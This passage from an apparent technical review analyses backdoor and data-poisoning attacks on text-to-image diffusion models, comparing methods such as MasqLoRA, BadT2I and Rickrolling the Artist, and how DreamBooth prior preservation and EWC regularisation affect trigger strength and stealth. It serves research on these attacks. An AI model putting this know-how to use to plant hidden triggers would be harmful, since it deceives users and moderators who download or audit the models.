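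The total objective adds this term, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, to a modified noise-prediction loss. The modification gives poisoned pictures more weight at the noisiest time steps, which determine an image's overall layout. At the setting Lyu and colleagues chose, a poisoned picture's loss has on average 3.5 times its normal weight. The poisoned 30% of pairs therefore receive about 60% of the nominal weight, although their actual influence also depends on the size of the errors. MasqLoRA thus weakens the benign pictures' regularising effect as well as moving the trigger's embedding.

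An experiment that varied $\lambda$ helps to separate the effects of these changes. With $\lambda=0$, which switches off the contrastive loss, Lyu and colleagues again found a low ASR. As they raised $\lambda$ to 1, the ASR rose sharply and levelled off. The contrastive loss therefore appears to account for most of MasqLoRA's gain in ASR over the baseline. Adapter size is an unlikely explanation, even though the MasqLoRA adapter in the main comparison has nearly twice as many parameters on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

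The full method reached an ASR of 99.8% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 99.6% on SDXL. The table compares it with the poisoned LoRA baseline and three attacks that change the base model: BadT2I, Huang and colleagues' personalisation attack, and EvilEdit, which edits selected weights directly. The parameter count for the personalisation attack matches that of the whole denoiser, so Lyu and colleagues apparently used the DreamBooth version. LPIPS measures the visible difference between two images made from the same prompt and starting noise, and lower values mean less change.

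| Method and base model | ASR | FID | LPIPS | CLIP score, benign prompt | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, SD 1.5 | 75.2% | 16.56 | 0.148 | 28.45 | 860 |
| Personalisation attack, SD 1.5 | 82.5% | 28.46 | 0.143 | 27.43 | 860 |
| EvilEdit, SD 1.5 | 98.3% | 16.31 | 0.135 | 28.31 | 19.2 |
| Poisoned LoRA, SD 1.5 | 5.4% | 15.54 | 0.117 | 32.26 | 15 |
| Poisoned LoRA, SDXL | 4.9% | 15.49 | 0.114 | 32.31 | 180 |
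| MasqLoRA, SD 1.5 | 99.8% | 15.97 | 0.118 | 31.42 | 28 |
| MasqLoRA, SDXL | 99.6% | 15.79 | 0.117 | 32.01 | 210 |

The ASR column is strong evidence that MasqLoRA is a more effective attack than the ordinary poisoned adapter. The FID and LPIPS columns are less useful for comparing it with the other attacks, because Lyu and colleagues measured the adapters against a benign LoRA adapter and the other attacks against the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.5. The adapters' better CLIP scores may partly reflect their training on car pictures, since the test prompt was "a photo of a car". MasqLoRA's CLIP score was 0.94 points lower than a benign adapter's on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.60 points lower on SDXL, a small loss in normal use.

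The classifier counted any cat as a success, just as CLIP counted any dog in Huang and colleagues' tests. The contrastive loss suits a general target like this because "cat" already has an embedding that the trigger's embedding can be trained to match. One particular cat has no such embedding, so the adapter would have to learn its appearance from the poisoned pictures. The 99.8% success rate therefore doesn't show how reliably MasqLoRA can reproduce an individual subject.

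### Leakage and stacked adapters

When Lyu and colleagues raised $\lambda$ above 1, FID got worse and the plain prompt "car" began to produce cats too. The benign pictures did not prevent this leakage, although they made up 70% of the training set. Lyu and colleagues do not say how often the leakage happened, so we can't tell how quickly it grows with $\lambda$.

The contrastive loss makes this kind of leakage likely. It pushes the trigger away from the clean encoder's embedding of "car", which stays fixed during training, but it doesn't penalise the adapted encoder for moving its own embedding of "car". Both words could therefore shift towards "cat" together, with only the benign pictures to keep "car" in place. Another term could tie the adapted embedding of "car" to its original value, but MasqLoRA doesn't include one.

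Training for too long also reduced image quality. The ASR levelled off after about 20 passes through the data, while FID was best at about 25 and then worsened. Lyu and colleagues tested different ranks for the text encoder and denoiser updates and chose 8 and 16, respectively. These experiments used the complete MasqLoRA objective, so they do not show whether a higher rank would have fixed the ordinary poisoned adapter.

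Users often load several adapters together, for example one for a character and another for a setting. Lyu and colleagues tested stacks of up to four MasqLoRA adapters on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The ASR fell from 99.8% with one adapter to 96.8% with two, 94.5% with three and 91.6% with four. The CLIP score for benign prompts stayed near 31 with up to three adapters but dropped to 27.3 with four, so the trigger still usually worked even when the model handled ordinary prompts less well. The test is only indirectly relevant to ordinary users, who are more likely to combine one backdoored adapter with several harmless ones.

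### Models with several text encoders

Moving a trigger's embedding is simplest in Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has one text encoder. SDXL has two text encoders, and Lyu and colleagues adapted both, averaging the encoders' similarity scores in the contrastive loss. Stable Diffusion 3 has three, and any encoder the attacker leaves unmodified still gives the denoiser a signal for a car.

*LoRango* (2026), which presents a competing attack, retests MasqLoRA. The ASR on SDXL was 90.3% with 3,000 images, lower than the 99.6% Lyu and colleagues reported. A smaller test with 20 images per model gave 90% on SDXL, 20% on Stable Diffusion 3 and 25% on FLUX. The drop on the two newer models is too large to be chance, even with such small samples. But researchers have less reason to tune a competitor's method than their own, so the true drop may be smaller.

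Reported success rates for the same attack can vary widely between groups. For Huang and colleagues' personalisation attack on SDXL, *LoRango* reports an attack success rate of 89.6%, while *Tuning Just Enough* reports 6%. The studies used different tests, but a gap this wide suggests that implementation details matter a great deal. When researchers reimplement another group's attack on a new model, a low success rate is therefore weak evidence that the model resists it.

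*Tuning Just Enough* examines which of Stable Diffusion 3's encoders an attacker has to change: CLIP-L, the larger CLIP-G or the much larger T5-XXL. The researchers left the denoiser unchanged and trained a modified copy of each encoder separately. One loss term moved the copy's embedding of a triggered prompt towards the original encoder's embedding of the target prompt. A second term kept the copy's embeddings of clean prompts close to the original ones. The second term is a form of regularisation that MasqLoRA's contrastive loss lacks.

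The trigger was a Cyrillic "о" in place of the Latin letter, which looks the same but is tokenised differently. The researchers tried modifying every combination of the three encoders, seven in all. They tested four kinds of target: replacing the whole scene, replacing an object (a dog with a cat, for instance), changing the style, and changing an action (such as pointing to touching). The table lists the smallest set of encoders that roughly matched the effect of modifying all three, and compares full training of that set with LoRA training.

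| Target | Encoders that had to change | ASR, full training | ASR, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole scene | CLIP-L, CLIP-G and T5-XXL | 97.8% | 99% |
| Object | CLIP-G | 100% | 99% |
| Style | CLIP-L and CLIP-G | 99.6% | 100% |
| Action | CLIP-L and CLIP-G | 76% | 77% |

Findings from single-encoder models therefore apply only partly to a model with three encoders. Changing one encoder was enough to replace an object, even though the other two still processed the original prompt. To replace the whole scene, the attacker had to change all three, as changing only the two CLIP encoders gave an attack success rate of 70%. Actions were hard to replace in every case, and the success rate did not rise above 76% even when T5-XXL was changed as well.

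The Cyrillic trigger probably makes the task easier, so the object result may not mean that MasqLoRA would work on Stable Diffusion 3 with a change to CLIP-G alone. The unmodified encoders may not recognise "dоg", spelled with a Cyrillic letter, as the word "dog", so their signal for a dog could be weak. With "cool car", they would receive two ordinary English words and produce a clear signal for a car. An experiment with a natural phrase as the trigger would show whether CLIP-G can still override the other two encoders.

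The comparison between full and LoRA training also bears on Lyu and colleagues' low-pass explanation. The LoRA versions trained between 6.3 and 11.4 million parameters, at most 0.2% of the 5.6 billion in the three encoders. Their ASRs stayed within about one point of full training, even with the second loss term limiting changes to the embeddings of clean prompts. A trigger can therefore be reliable despite both low rank and regularisation when the loss acts directly on the text embeddings. The comparison doesn't cover the noise-prediction loss that Lyu and colleagues' baseline used, and an unusual character may be easier to separate from normal text than "cool car" is from "car".

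## The prior preservation loss and its effect on a trigger

DreamBooth's prior preservation loss trains the model on class images, which are pictures of the general class that the model generated before fine-tuning. In ordinary personalisation, a single class prompt such as "a dog" covers both the noun in the caption and the animal in the photographs. A backdoor might pair a caption about a car with photographs of a dog, so one class prompt cannot cover both.

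### The two parts of the loss

Ruiz and colleagues wrote the loss for Imagen. Le, Phung and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-DreamBooth*, a study of protective noise for personal photographs, give the version for models that predict noise. In the notation used so far, it is

$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[\left\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\big(z_t,t,\tau(y_s)\big)\right\|_2^2+\lambda\left\|\epsilon'-\epsilon_\theta\big(z'_{t'},t',\tau(y_c)\big)\right\|_2^2\right].$$

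The first term is the usual noise-prediction loss on the subject. Its noisy latent $z_t$ comes from one of the user's photographs, and $y_s$ is the prompt with the identifier, such as "a [V] dog". The second term is the prior preservation loss. Its noisy latent $z'_{t'}$ comes from a class image, and $y_c$ is the class prompt, "a dog". The two terms use separate noise samples and time steps. The weight of the second term is $\lambda$, and setting it to zero switches the regularisation off.

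Ruiz and colleagues used about 1,000 class images with $\lambda=1$ but note that fewer can be enough. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *Preserve and Personalize*, give 100 to 200 as the usual number.

With $\lambda=1$ the two terms have equal weight, no matter how many pictures each uses. If a run of 1,000 steps uses one photograph and one class image per step, each of four photographs appears 250 times and each of 1,000 class images appears once. The model can easily memorise the photographs but has little chance to memorise the class images.

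The clean model generated the class images, so it already predicts the noise in them about as well as it can, and the second term has little effect at first. Once training on the photographs starts to change what the model draws for "a dog", the error on the class images rises and the second term pushes the weights back.

### Language drift and lost variety

The prior preservation loss addresses two problems. The first is language drift, a term Ruiz and colleagues took from research on language models. The second is reduced variety, where the model repeats the poses and viewpoints of the few photographs, especially after long training.

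To measure both, they fine-tuned Imagen on 15 subjects with and without the loss.

| Measure | Without the loss | With the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of plain class images to the subject (lower is better) | 0.664 | 0.493 |
| Variety among images of the subject (higher is better) | 0.371 | 0.391 |
| Likeness to the subject, DINO (higher is better) | 0.712 | 0.684 |
| Match to the prompt, CLIP-T (higher is better) | 0.306 | 0.308 |

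The first row compares pictures from the class prompt with real photographs of the subject, again using DINO. Without the loss, pictures of "a dog" scored 0.664 for similarity to the user's dog, and pictures meant to show that dog scored 0.712, so the identifier had almost stopped making a difference. With the loss, the gap grew from 0.048 to 0.191. This is good evidence that the loss reduces drift, but not that it removes drift, because the comparison lacks a score for Imagen before fine-tuning.

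The evidence on variety is weaker. A gain of 0.020 over 15 subjects is small, and there is no figure for how much the score varies between training runs.

The likeness score is the most relevant one for a backdoor. Regularisation lowered it by 0.028 points, or about 4%, so it barely weakened the link between the identifier and the subject. But the captions in this test named the correct class. Ruiz and colleagues found that a wrong class noun increases training time and language drift, so the drop for a trigger is probably larger than 4%.

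DreamBooth also reports that the prior preservation loss allows longer training without overfitting. An attacker could use the extra training to recover some of the trigger strength that regularisation removes.

### Damage to ordinary class images

A fall in similarity to the subject doesn't prove that the class images are still good, because a blurred, unrealistic cat also looks less like the user's cat. Zeng and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on photographs of particular cats and then prompted it with "a photo of cat". After 200 steps, DreamBooth with the prior preservation loss produced blurrier and less realistic cats than their own method, which does not use the loss. They accept that the loss preserves variety but argue that it can reduce image quality, increasingly so as training continues.

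The evidence consists of example pictures from two sets of cat photographs. The tested method also differs from DreamBooth in that it learns a new embedding for the identifier before fine-tuning the denoiser, so the comparison can't show that the loss caused the blur. A plain DreamBooth run with the loss switched off would have been a better control. The explanation is still plausible, because a model that trains on its own pictures also trains on their flaws.

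The loss also slows training. Zeng and colleagues estimate that generating 1,000 class images can double or triple the total training time, and Kim and colleagues found that producing the class images took up most of the time. This gives users a practical reason to leave the loss off, whether or not they have thought about backdoors.

### Choosing the class images

Using existing photographs as class images would remove the need to generate any. Ulusan and Kiefer (2025) tried this with portraits in *Generating Synthetic Data via Augmentations for Improved Facial Resemblance*. They fine-tuned a version of SDXL on pictures of individual people and used two collections of Flickr photographs as class images, one of general portraits and one of people in suits.

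After a few training steps, the model could no longer properly draw "a man" or "a woman". With further training, it either produced deformed shapes or overfitted the subject's photographs. A purple tint in its images was an early sign of this failure.

Ulusan and Kiefer explain that the Flickr photographs differed too much from what the model already drew for those words, including in cropping and field of view. This fits the way the loss works. The second term is nearly inactive at the start when it uses the model's own pictures, but with outside photographs it pulls the class prompt towards the new collection from the first step. It then becomes a second fine-tuning task and no longer keeps the model near its earlier behaviour.

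The result is a reason for caution about outside photographs, but it does not prove that they always fail. Ulusan and Kiefer describe it with example pictures and give no measurements. They also chose settings that favour facial likeness over flexibility, and they say a high learning rate made the problem worse. Training at a lower learning rate, with photographs closer to the model's own output, might have worked.

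Outside photographs also make it riskier to plant a trigger in secret. If the class images for "car" all come from one photo collection, images generated from the plain car prompt may take on that collection's style. Anyone who compares the model with the clean version could notice the difference without finding the trigger.

The class images can also be deliberately similar to the subject. *DreamTuner* (2023), a method for personalising from a single picture, generates them from the reference picture and a detailed caption of it. The class prompt then already produces something close to the subject, and the model has to learn the fine details that distinguish the two. At the opposite extreme, a backdoor that uses cars as class images and a dog as its target requires the identifier to account for the whole difference between a car and that dog.

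### What the loss protects in a backdoored model

Suppose an attacker keeps the prior preservation loss and trains on dog photographs captioned "a photo of a [V] car". The natural class prompt is "a photo of a car", from which the clean model generates images of cars. The effects differ across four kinds of prompt.

None of the car pictures has the trigger in its caption, so the second term does not directly oppose the trigger. But the two prompts have similar text vectors, so each correction to "car" also pulls the trigger partway back towards cars.

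The prior preservation loss directly protects the plain prompt "car", which is the prompt a user or moderator is most likely to try after seeing a model advertised for drawing cars.

The plain prompt "dog" gets no direct protection, because there are no class images of dogs. The model trains repeatedly on one dog, and that dog's markings could start to appear on other dogs. If the attacker chose "dog" as the class prompt, the loss would protect "dog" and leave "car" exposed. The method also allows someone to use both class prompts and divide the class images between them.

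The loss also doesn't protect prompts that combine "[V]" with another noun, such as "[V] house". It may even increase the effect on them. If "car" has to keep its old meaning, the model must rely on "[V]" to tell the two captions apart, and "[V]" also appears in these prompts.

Kim and colleagues provide some evidence that protection is limited to the chosen class. They trained a small diffusion model on five clusters of points in a plane and then fine-tuned it on a sixth. Ordinary fine-tuning did not preserve the original clusters. With prior preservation for one of them, the model partly kept that cluster but not the other four. They show the result as plots, and points in a plane are very different from pictures of cars and dogs, but the pattern is what one would expect from the loss.

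They also offer a proof that fine-tuning with class images can still move a model away from its original distribution of images. The proof assumes that training continues until the model reproduces its new training data. It shows that the loss does not guarantee that the original distribution is preserved, but it gives little indication of how much damage a few hundred steps would do.

This limitation matters because fine-tuning on a mismatched caption can damage many unrelated prompts. Huang and colleagues tested their DreamBooth backdoors, which were probably trained without prior preservation, on plain prompts for seven kinds of object. When prompted for a car, the five models with a "[V] fridge" trigger produced a recognisable one in only 33% of pictures on average, although none of their fine-tuning captions mentioned a car. The five models with a "[V] car" trigger produced a recognisable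 fridge in 12% of pictures when prompted for one. Prior preservation might have left most of this damage in place even if it had fully protected the trigger's own noun.

"Dog" prompts worked slightly better, and 43% of the pictures were recognisable as dogs. This average leaves out the two models whose target was a dog, because Huang and colleagues did not test any model on the plain name of its own target. Their figures therefore cannot show whether the target dog also appeared when the prompt was just "dog".

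Their sample pictures give a different impression from these figures. For one DreamBooth model with the trigger "[V] car", they conclude that the model links the dog mostly to "[V]", while "car" and "dog" keep their normal meanings. With "beautiful car" as the trigger, both words changed. The "[V] car" samples look like the result of training with prior preservation, but the measured damage suggests training without it. The measurements deserve more weight than a few samples because they use 100 pictures per prompt and model.

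### A worked example with two similar prompts

A small calculation with made-up numbers illustrates why protecting "car" can weaken the trigger and also make "[V]" more powerful.

We treat one layer of the denoiser as a matrix. Let the unit vectors $h_t$ and $h_c$ represent the trigger "[V] car" and the class prompt "car", with a cosine similarity of 0.9. Let the unit vector $b$ be the change in the layer's output that would turn a car into the target dog. Fine-tuning adds a matrix $\Delta W$ to the layer. We measure its size as the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

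Without the prior preservation loss, the only requirement is $\Delta W h_t=b$. The smallest matrix that meets it is

$$\Delta W=b\,h_t^{\top},$$

which has size 1. Its effect on the class prompt is

$$\Delta W h_c=b\,(h_t^{\top}h_c)=0.9\,b .$$

The plain car prompt therefore moves 90% of the way to the dog, although no training picture had that caption.

Now suppose that the class prompt must not move at all, so $\Delta W h_c=0$. Split the trigger's vector into a part that it shares with "car" and a part that it doesn't:

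$$h_t=0.9\,h_c+s\,v,\qquad s=\sqrt{1-0.9^2}=\sqrt{0.19}\approx0.44 .$$

Here $v$ has length 1 and is perpendicular to $h_c$. It represents what "[V]" adds to the prompt. Only this part can carry the change, and the smallest suitable matrix is

$$\Delta W=\frac{1}{s}\,b\,v^{\top}.$$

Moving the trigger all the way to the dog now takes a change of size $1/\sqrt{0.19}\approx2.3$, up from 1. If training stops when the change has size 1, the best matrix is $b\,v^{\top}$, which moves the trigger only 44% of the way.

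Suppose "[V]" is used with an unrelated noun whose vector $h_n$ is perpendicular to both $h_c$ and $v$. Assume that "[V]" adds the same part $v$ to every noun, so the combined prompt has the vector $0.9\,h_n+s\,v$. Without the loss, this prompt moves by $h_t^{\top}(0.9\,h_n+s\,v)=s^2=0.19$, or 19%. With "car" held fixed and the trigger fully planted, it moves by $(1/s)\times s=1$, or 100%.

The same method applies to "dog". If its vector has a similarity of 0.5 with "car" and none with $v$, "dog" moves by $0.9\times0.5=0.45$ without the loss and does not move when "car" is held fixed.

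| Prompt | No prior preservation | "Car" fixed, trigger fully planted | "Car" fixed, change of size 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "[V] car" | 100% | 100% | 44% |
| "car" | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| "[V]" with an unrelated noun | 19% | 100% | 44% |
| "dog" | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| Size of the weight change | 1 | 2.3 | 1 |

In this example, protecting "car" also protects "dog", because the change could affect "dog" only through its similarity to "car". This assumes that "dog" has nothing in common with $v$. If the two vectors overlapped, "dog" would change too, because the loss contains no term for it.

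The more similar the two prompts are, the larger the weight change needed to protect "car". At a cosine similarity of 0.5, the change would have to be 1.15 times as large as it would be without that protection, and at 0.99 about seven times as large. A trigger made from an ordinary adjective, such as "nice car", may therefore be harder to separate from "car" than one with an unusual identifier, if its vector is closer to that of the plain noun.

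### Why the length of training matters

The real loss does not hold "car" exactly in place. It penalises changes after they have happened, so the trigger and the class prompt can move together early in training. The same example can show this. Let $p$ be the share of the way that the trigger has moved to the dog and $q$ the share for the class prompt. With $\lambda=1$ and very small steps of plain gradient descent, in convenient units of training time $u$,

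$$p=1-\tfrac12\left(e^{-0.1u}+e^{-1.9u}\right),\qquad q=\tfrac12\left(e^{-0.1u}-e^{-1.9u}\right).$$

The rates 1.9 and 0.1 are one plus and one minus the cosine similarity, so training acts 19 times faster on what the two prompts have in common than on what separates them. At first both prompts move towards the dog. The class prompt, "car", moves about 40% of the way before it slowly recovers. By that point the trigger has moved about 55% of the way, and it keeps getting stronger.

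Without the loss, the trigger reaches 95% after 3 units of training. With the loss it needs about 23 units, but by then "car" has moved only 5% of the way. A short regularised run can therefore leave a weak trigger and noticeable leakage, while a long one can produce a strong trigger with little leakage. In the example, one matrix can satisfy both terms completely, so any $\lambda$ above zero leads to the same end point, although changing $\lambda$ alters the speed and the route.

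Several simplifications limit how well these figures apply to a real model. In a real model, cross-attention receives a vector for every token, not one for the whole prompt, and the text encoder changes the vector for "[V]" or "car" according to the words before it. The denoiser has many layers, and DreamBooth also trains layers that never receive the text directly. Changes in those layers can affect every prompt, which may be why Huang and colleagues found such widespread damage. Optimisers used in real training also don't necessarily find the smallest weight change.

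The example shows the direction of each effect and that the effects are linked, but the distance a prompt moves does not predict the attack success rate. A trigger that has moved 44% of the way might produce a car every time, a dog every time or a strange mixture.

### Clean cars under the trigger's own caption

One experiment by Huang and colleagues looks like a test of prior preservation, because it mixes pictures of the target with pictures of ordinary cars generated by the clean model. They always used six training pictures and varied how many showed the target dog. The rest showed cars for the trigger "[V] car" and presumably fridges for "[V] fridge". When only two pictures showed the dog, the ASR was at most 2% in every case. The table gives the ASR for larger numbers of dog pictures.

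| Dogs among the six pictures | Textual Inversion, "[V] car" | Textual Inversion, "[V] fridge" | DreamBooth, "[V] car" | DreamBooth, "[V] fridge" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 49% | 0% | 60% |
| 4 | 73% | 77% | 3% | 100% |
| 5 | 98% | 99% | 15% | 100% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 77% | 100% |

With DreamBooth and "[V] car", replacing one of the six dog pictures with a car cut the ASR from 77% to 15%. Sampling error on 100 images is too small to explain the drop. The model still trained on five dog pictures, so having one fewer is also an unlikely explanation. But each figure comes from a single training run, and a run with five dogs and no car would have shown more clearly how much of the drop the car caused.

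The experiment does not show that even a little prior preservation nearly destroys a DreamBooth trigger, because all six training pictures, five dog pictures and one car picture, had the same caption, "[V] car". No change to the weights can make that prompt always produce a dog and also always produce a car. At best, the model could draw each in proportion to the training pictures, which would mean a dog about 83% of the time.

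Prior preservation puts the car pictures under a different caption, "car". A model can fit both sets of examples by learning to respond to "[V]". In the linear example, a solution exists whenever the two prompt vectors point in different directions, though finding it may take a long time.

The success rates also don't match the proportions in the training set. When five of the six training images showed a dog, DreamBooth produced a dog 15% of the time for "[V] car" and 100% of the time for "[V] fridge". This fits the idea that "car" is harder to displace than "fridge", so the effect of prior preservation on a trigger may also depend strongly on the noun.

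The experiment can still provide a rough lower limit on the ASR of a regularised trigger. If the model could not tell "[V] car" from "car", training with $\lambda=1$ would resemble training on equal numbers of dogs and cars under one caption, as in the three-dog case. DreamBooth's ASR in that case was 0% for "[V] car" and 60% for "[V] fridge". Real captions do differ, so a regularised trigger should do better than this after the same amount of training, but probably not as well as the 77% and 100% that Huang and colleagues found with six dogs.

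### The missing comparison

Neither of the two main studies tested the prior preservation loss and a trigger together. Ruiz and colleagues compared training with and without the loss but did not plant a backdoor. Huang and colleagues planted backdoors but did not report success rates for the same trigger with and without the loss. Any claim about the loss's effect on a trigger is therefore an inference from how the loss works and from experiments designed for other purposes.

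Lyu and colleagues' poisoned LoRA baseline had an attack success rate (ASR) of 5.4%. It comes closer because its benign car pictures had their own caption, but it does not isolate the effect of those pictures either.

A direct test would train a model on the same trigger and target several times, with and without the loss, and with "car", "dog" or both as class prompts. It would measure how often the target appears for "[V] car", "car", "dog" and "[V]" with other nouns. To detect leakage into "dog", researchers would have to compare the generated pictures with the target dog, as Ruiz and colleagues did with DINO.

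The test should also vary the length of training. At 300 steps, the loss might appear to be a strong defence only because the trigger had not had time to form. If a longer run brought the ASR back up while plain car prompts still produced normal images, the loss would have made the backdoor harder to notice.

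## Penalties for departing from the clean model

The prior preservation loss preserves the model's behaviour only on the class prompts that the trainer chooses. Two other kinds of regularisation are meant to preserve more of that behaviour. Output matching trains the model to reproduce a frozen clean copy's outputs on a large sample of ordinary prompts. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to the weights, with a larger penalty for weights that matter more to earlier behaviour. Researchers have tested both on models with a trigger, so there is more direct evidence of their effect on the ASR than of prior preservation's.

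### Matching a frozen copy's outputs

*Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022) used output matching in one of the earliest backdoor attacks on a text-to-image model. Its main trigger is a Cyrillic "о" in place of the Latin letter, and the target is a fixed prompt such as "A white teapot". The attacker makes two copies of the text encoder from Stable Diffusion 1.4, freezes one as a reference $E$ and trains the other, $\tilde E$. The denoiser doesn't change, and training needs only captions.

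The backdoor loss moves $\tilde E$'s embedding of any caption with the trigger towards $E$'s embedding of the target prompt. The utility loss is the regularisation term:

$$L_{\text{utility}}=\frac{1}{|X'|}\sum_{w\in X'}d\big(E(w),\tilde E(w)\big),\qquad L=L_{\text{utility}}+\beta L_{\text{backdoor}} .$$

$X'$ is a batch of captions without the trigger, and $d$ is the negative cosine similarity. The standard setting is $\beta=0.1$, which gives the utility loss ten times the weight of the backdoor loss. Each step uses 128 clean captions and 32 with the trigger, and planting one backdoor takes less than two minutes.

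Struppek and colleagues tested the balance between the two losses by training five encoders at each setting, each with a different target prompt. The table shows the averages. "Trigger to target" is the cosine similarity between the triggered prompt's embedding and the target's, and "clean prompts" is the similarity between the backdoored and clean encoders' embeddings of captions without the trigger. FID compares pictures from clean prompts with real photographs. The last column is the CLIP score (multiplied by 100) between pictures from triggered prompts and the target prompt.

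| Setting | Trigger to target | Clean prompts | FID | Picture to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No utility loss | 0.99 | 0.27 | 155.5 | 29.1 |
| β = 10 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 140.9 | 32.1 |
| β = 1 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 16.9 | 31.5 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 17.5 | 30.8 |
| β = 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 17.6 | 29.6 |
| β = 0.001 | 0.35 | 0.98 | 17.7 | 19.0 |
| β = 0 (utility loss only) | 0.26 | 0.99 | 17.7 | 15.7 |

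Without the utility loss, the trigger works but the encoder no longer handles ordinary prompts. At β = 10, the utility loss has too little weight to prevent similar damage. At β = 1 and below, FID stays close to the unmodified model's 17.1, and the trigger still works well down to β = 0.01. Too much regularisation suppresses the trigger. At β = 0.001, the pictures match the target only slightly better than without backdoor training. The extra regularisation has no benefit, since clean-prompt similarity is already 0.98 at β = 1.

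These results are strong evidence that output matching and a reliable trigger are compatible, at least for triggers like a Cyrillic letter. Such letters rarely appear in English captions, so the two losses probably conflict less than they would with a phrase like "nice car".

Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, applied the same idea to the denoiser. Their attack is BadT2I, which Huang and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues used for comparison. Its regularisation term is

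$$L_{\text{reg}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left\|\epsilon_\theta\big(z_t,t,\tau(y)\big)-\hat\epsilon\big(z_t,t,\tau(y)\big)\right\|_2^2\right],$$

where $\hat\epsilon$ is a frozen copy of the clean denoiser. The total loss gives this term and the backdoor loss a weight of 0.5 each.

Prior preservation trains the denoiser to predict the actual noise in a picture, whereas output matching trains it to reproduce the frozen copy's estimate. The two denoisers start out identical, so the output-matching penalty is zero at first, whatever pictures the trainer uses. It should therefore avoid the problem Ulusan and Kiefer had with outside photographs, which pulled the model towards a new style from the first step.

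BadT2I's trigger is a zero-width space, a character that text encoders can read but people can't see. Zhai and colleagues tested three kinds of target on Stable Diffusion 1.4. ASR was 88.5% to 98.8% for adding a small picture to the corner of the image, 65.8% for replacing a dog with a cat, 73% for replacing a motorbike with a bicycle, and 60.1% to 75.7% for adding a style such as watercolour. FID stayed between 12.75 and 13.44, compared with 12.97 for the clean model.

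The study used a separately trained image classifier to judge each kind of target. The object classifier was a little over 90% accurate, so the object results could be several points off. The two object results average 69.4%. Huang and colleagues give the same figure for BadT2I, so they probably took it from this study.

For the corner picture, Zhai and colleagues also trained models without the regularisation term on mixtures of poisoned and normal pairs. The regularised models had better FID and reproduced the corner picture more accurately at every setting. However, Zhai and colleagues varied the share of poisoned pairs in the unregularised runs and a loss weight in the regularised runs, so the two sets may have used different amounts of poisoned data.

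### Penalising changes to important weights

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced EWC for networks that learn one task after another. Its loss is

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2 .$$

$L_{\text{new}}$ is the loss on the new task, $\theta_i$ is a weight and $\theta_i^*$ is its value before the new training. $\lambda$ sets the strength of the whole penalty. $F_i$ is the weight's importance to the old task, taken from the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that ties each weight to its old value and is stiffer for important weights.

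Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, gives the definition of the Fisher weights for a network that assigns a probability $p_\theta(y|x)$ to each output $y$ for an input $x$:

$$F_i=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\theta^*}(y|x)}\left[\left(\left.\frac{\partial\log p_\theta(y|x)}{\partial\theta_i}\right|_{\theta=\theta^*}\right)^2\right].$$

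We compute $F_i$ by running inputs from the old task through the old network and sampling outputs from its predictions. We measure how much the log-probability of each output changes when weight $i$ changes slightly, square the result, and average over inputs and outputs. A weight that barely affects the old predictions has an $F_i$ near zero and can change freely.

For example, suppose a model has two weights, A with a Fisher value of 10 and B with a Fisher value of 0.1. Let $a$ and $b$ be the changes in A and B, and suppose the trigger is fully planted when $a+b=1$. The new loss is then $\tfrac12(1-a-b)^2$. We estimate damage to old behaviour as $\tfrac12(10a^2+0.1b^2)$, which is the EWC penalty at $\lambda=1$.

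| Penalty | Change in A | Change in B | Trigger planted | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100% | 1.26 |
| Equal for both weights (5.05 each) | 0.14 | 0.14 | 28% | 0.10 |
| EWC, λ = 1 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 91% | 0.04 |
| EWC, λ = 10 | 0.005 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.01 |
| EWC, λ = 100 | 0.001 | 0.09 | 9% | 0.0004 |

An equal penalty blocks most of the new learning and still allows more damage than EWC at λ = 1. Kirkpatrick and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a network on a series of digit-recognition tasks. With an equal penalty, the network retained much of what it had learned on the first task but could not learn the second properly, while with EWC it learned both.

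At λ = 100, the model keeps almost all of its old behaviour because it has hardly learned anything. Near-perfect results on clean prompts can therefore mean that the penalty was too strong for the trigger to form. The trigger weakens gradually as λ rises, but a success threshold can make the change look sudden. With a threshold of 95%, for example, a trigger planted 91% of the way, as at λ = 1, would count as a complete failure.

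The same value of λ does not mean the same thing in every study. Van de Ven compared several common ways of computing the Fisher weights on an image-recognition test and found that the best λ differed between them by orders of magnitude, although the best accuracies were all about 99%. On a harder test, exact computation reached 84.9% accuracy, compared with 83.3% to 83.8% for the common approximations and 69.5% without EWC. Anyone who claims that EWC is too strict or too weak for a task therefore needs to test a range of strengths with their own implementation.

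### Fixed and adaptive EWC on style adapters

*Beyond the False Trade-off* (Lu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested EWC on backdoors in the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5. EWC with a fixed strength reduced the ASR to 0% on models with a style adapter, while a version that adjusts its strength during training had an ASR of about 100%.

They train a copy of the encoder with the loss

$$L=w_bL_{\text{bd}}+w_uL_{\text{utl}}+w_xL_{\text{cross}}+\lambda L_{\text{ewc}} .$$

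$L_{\text{bd}}$ is one minus the cosine similarity between a triggered prompt's embedding and a fixed target embedding. $L_{\text{utl}}$ trains the encoder to match the frozen clean encoder's outputs on clean prompts, and $L_{\text{cross}}$ is an optional term that does the same for mismatched prompts. Both versions of EWC therefore also include output matching. They estimate the Fisher weights once, from 512 clean prompts.

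The adaptive version compares how far clean prompts have drifted with how far the trigger still has to go:

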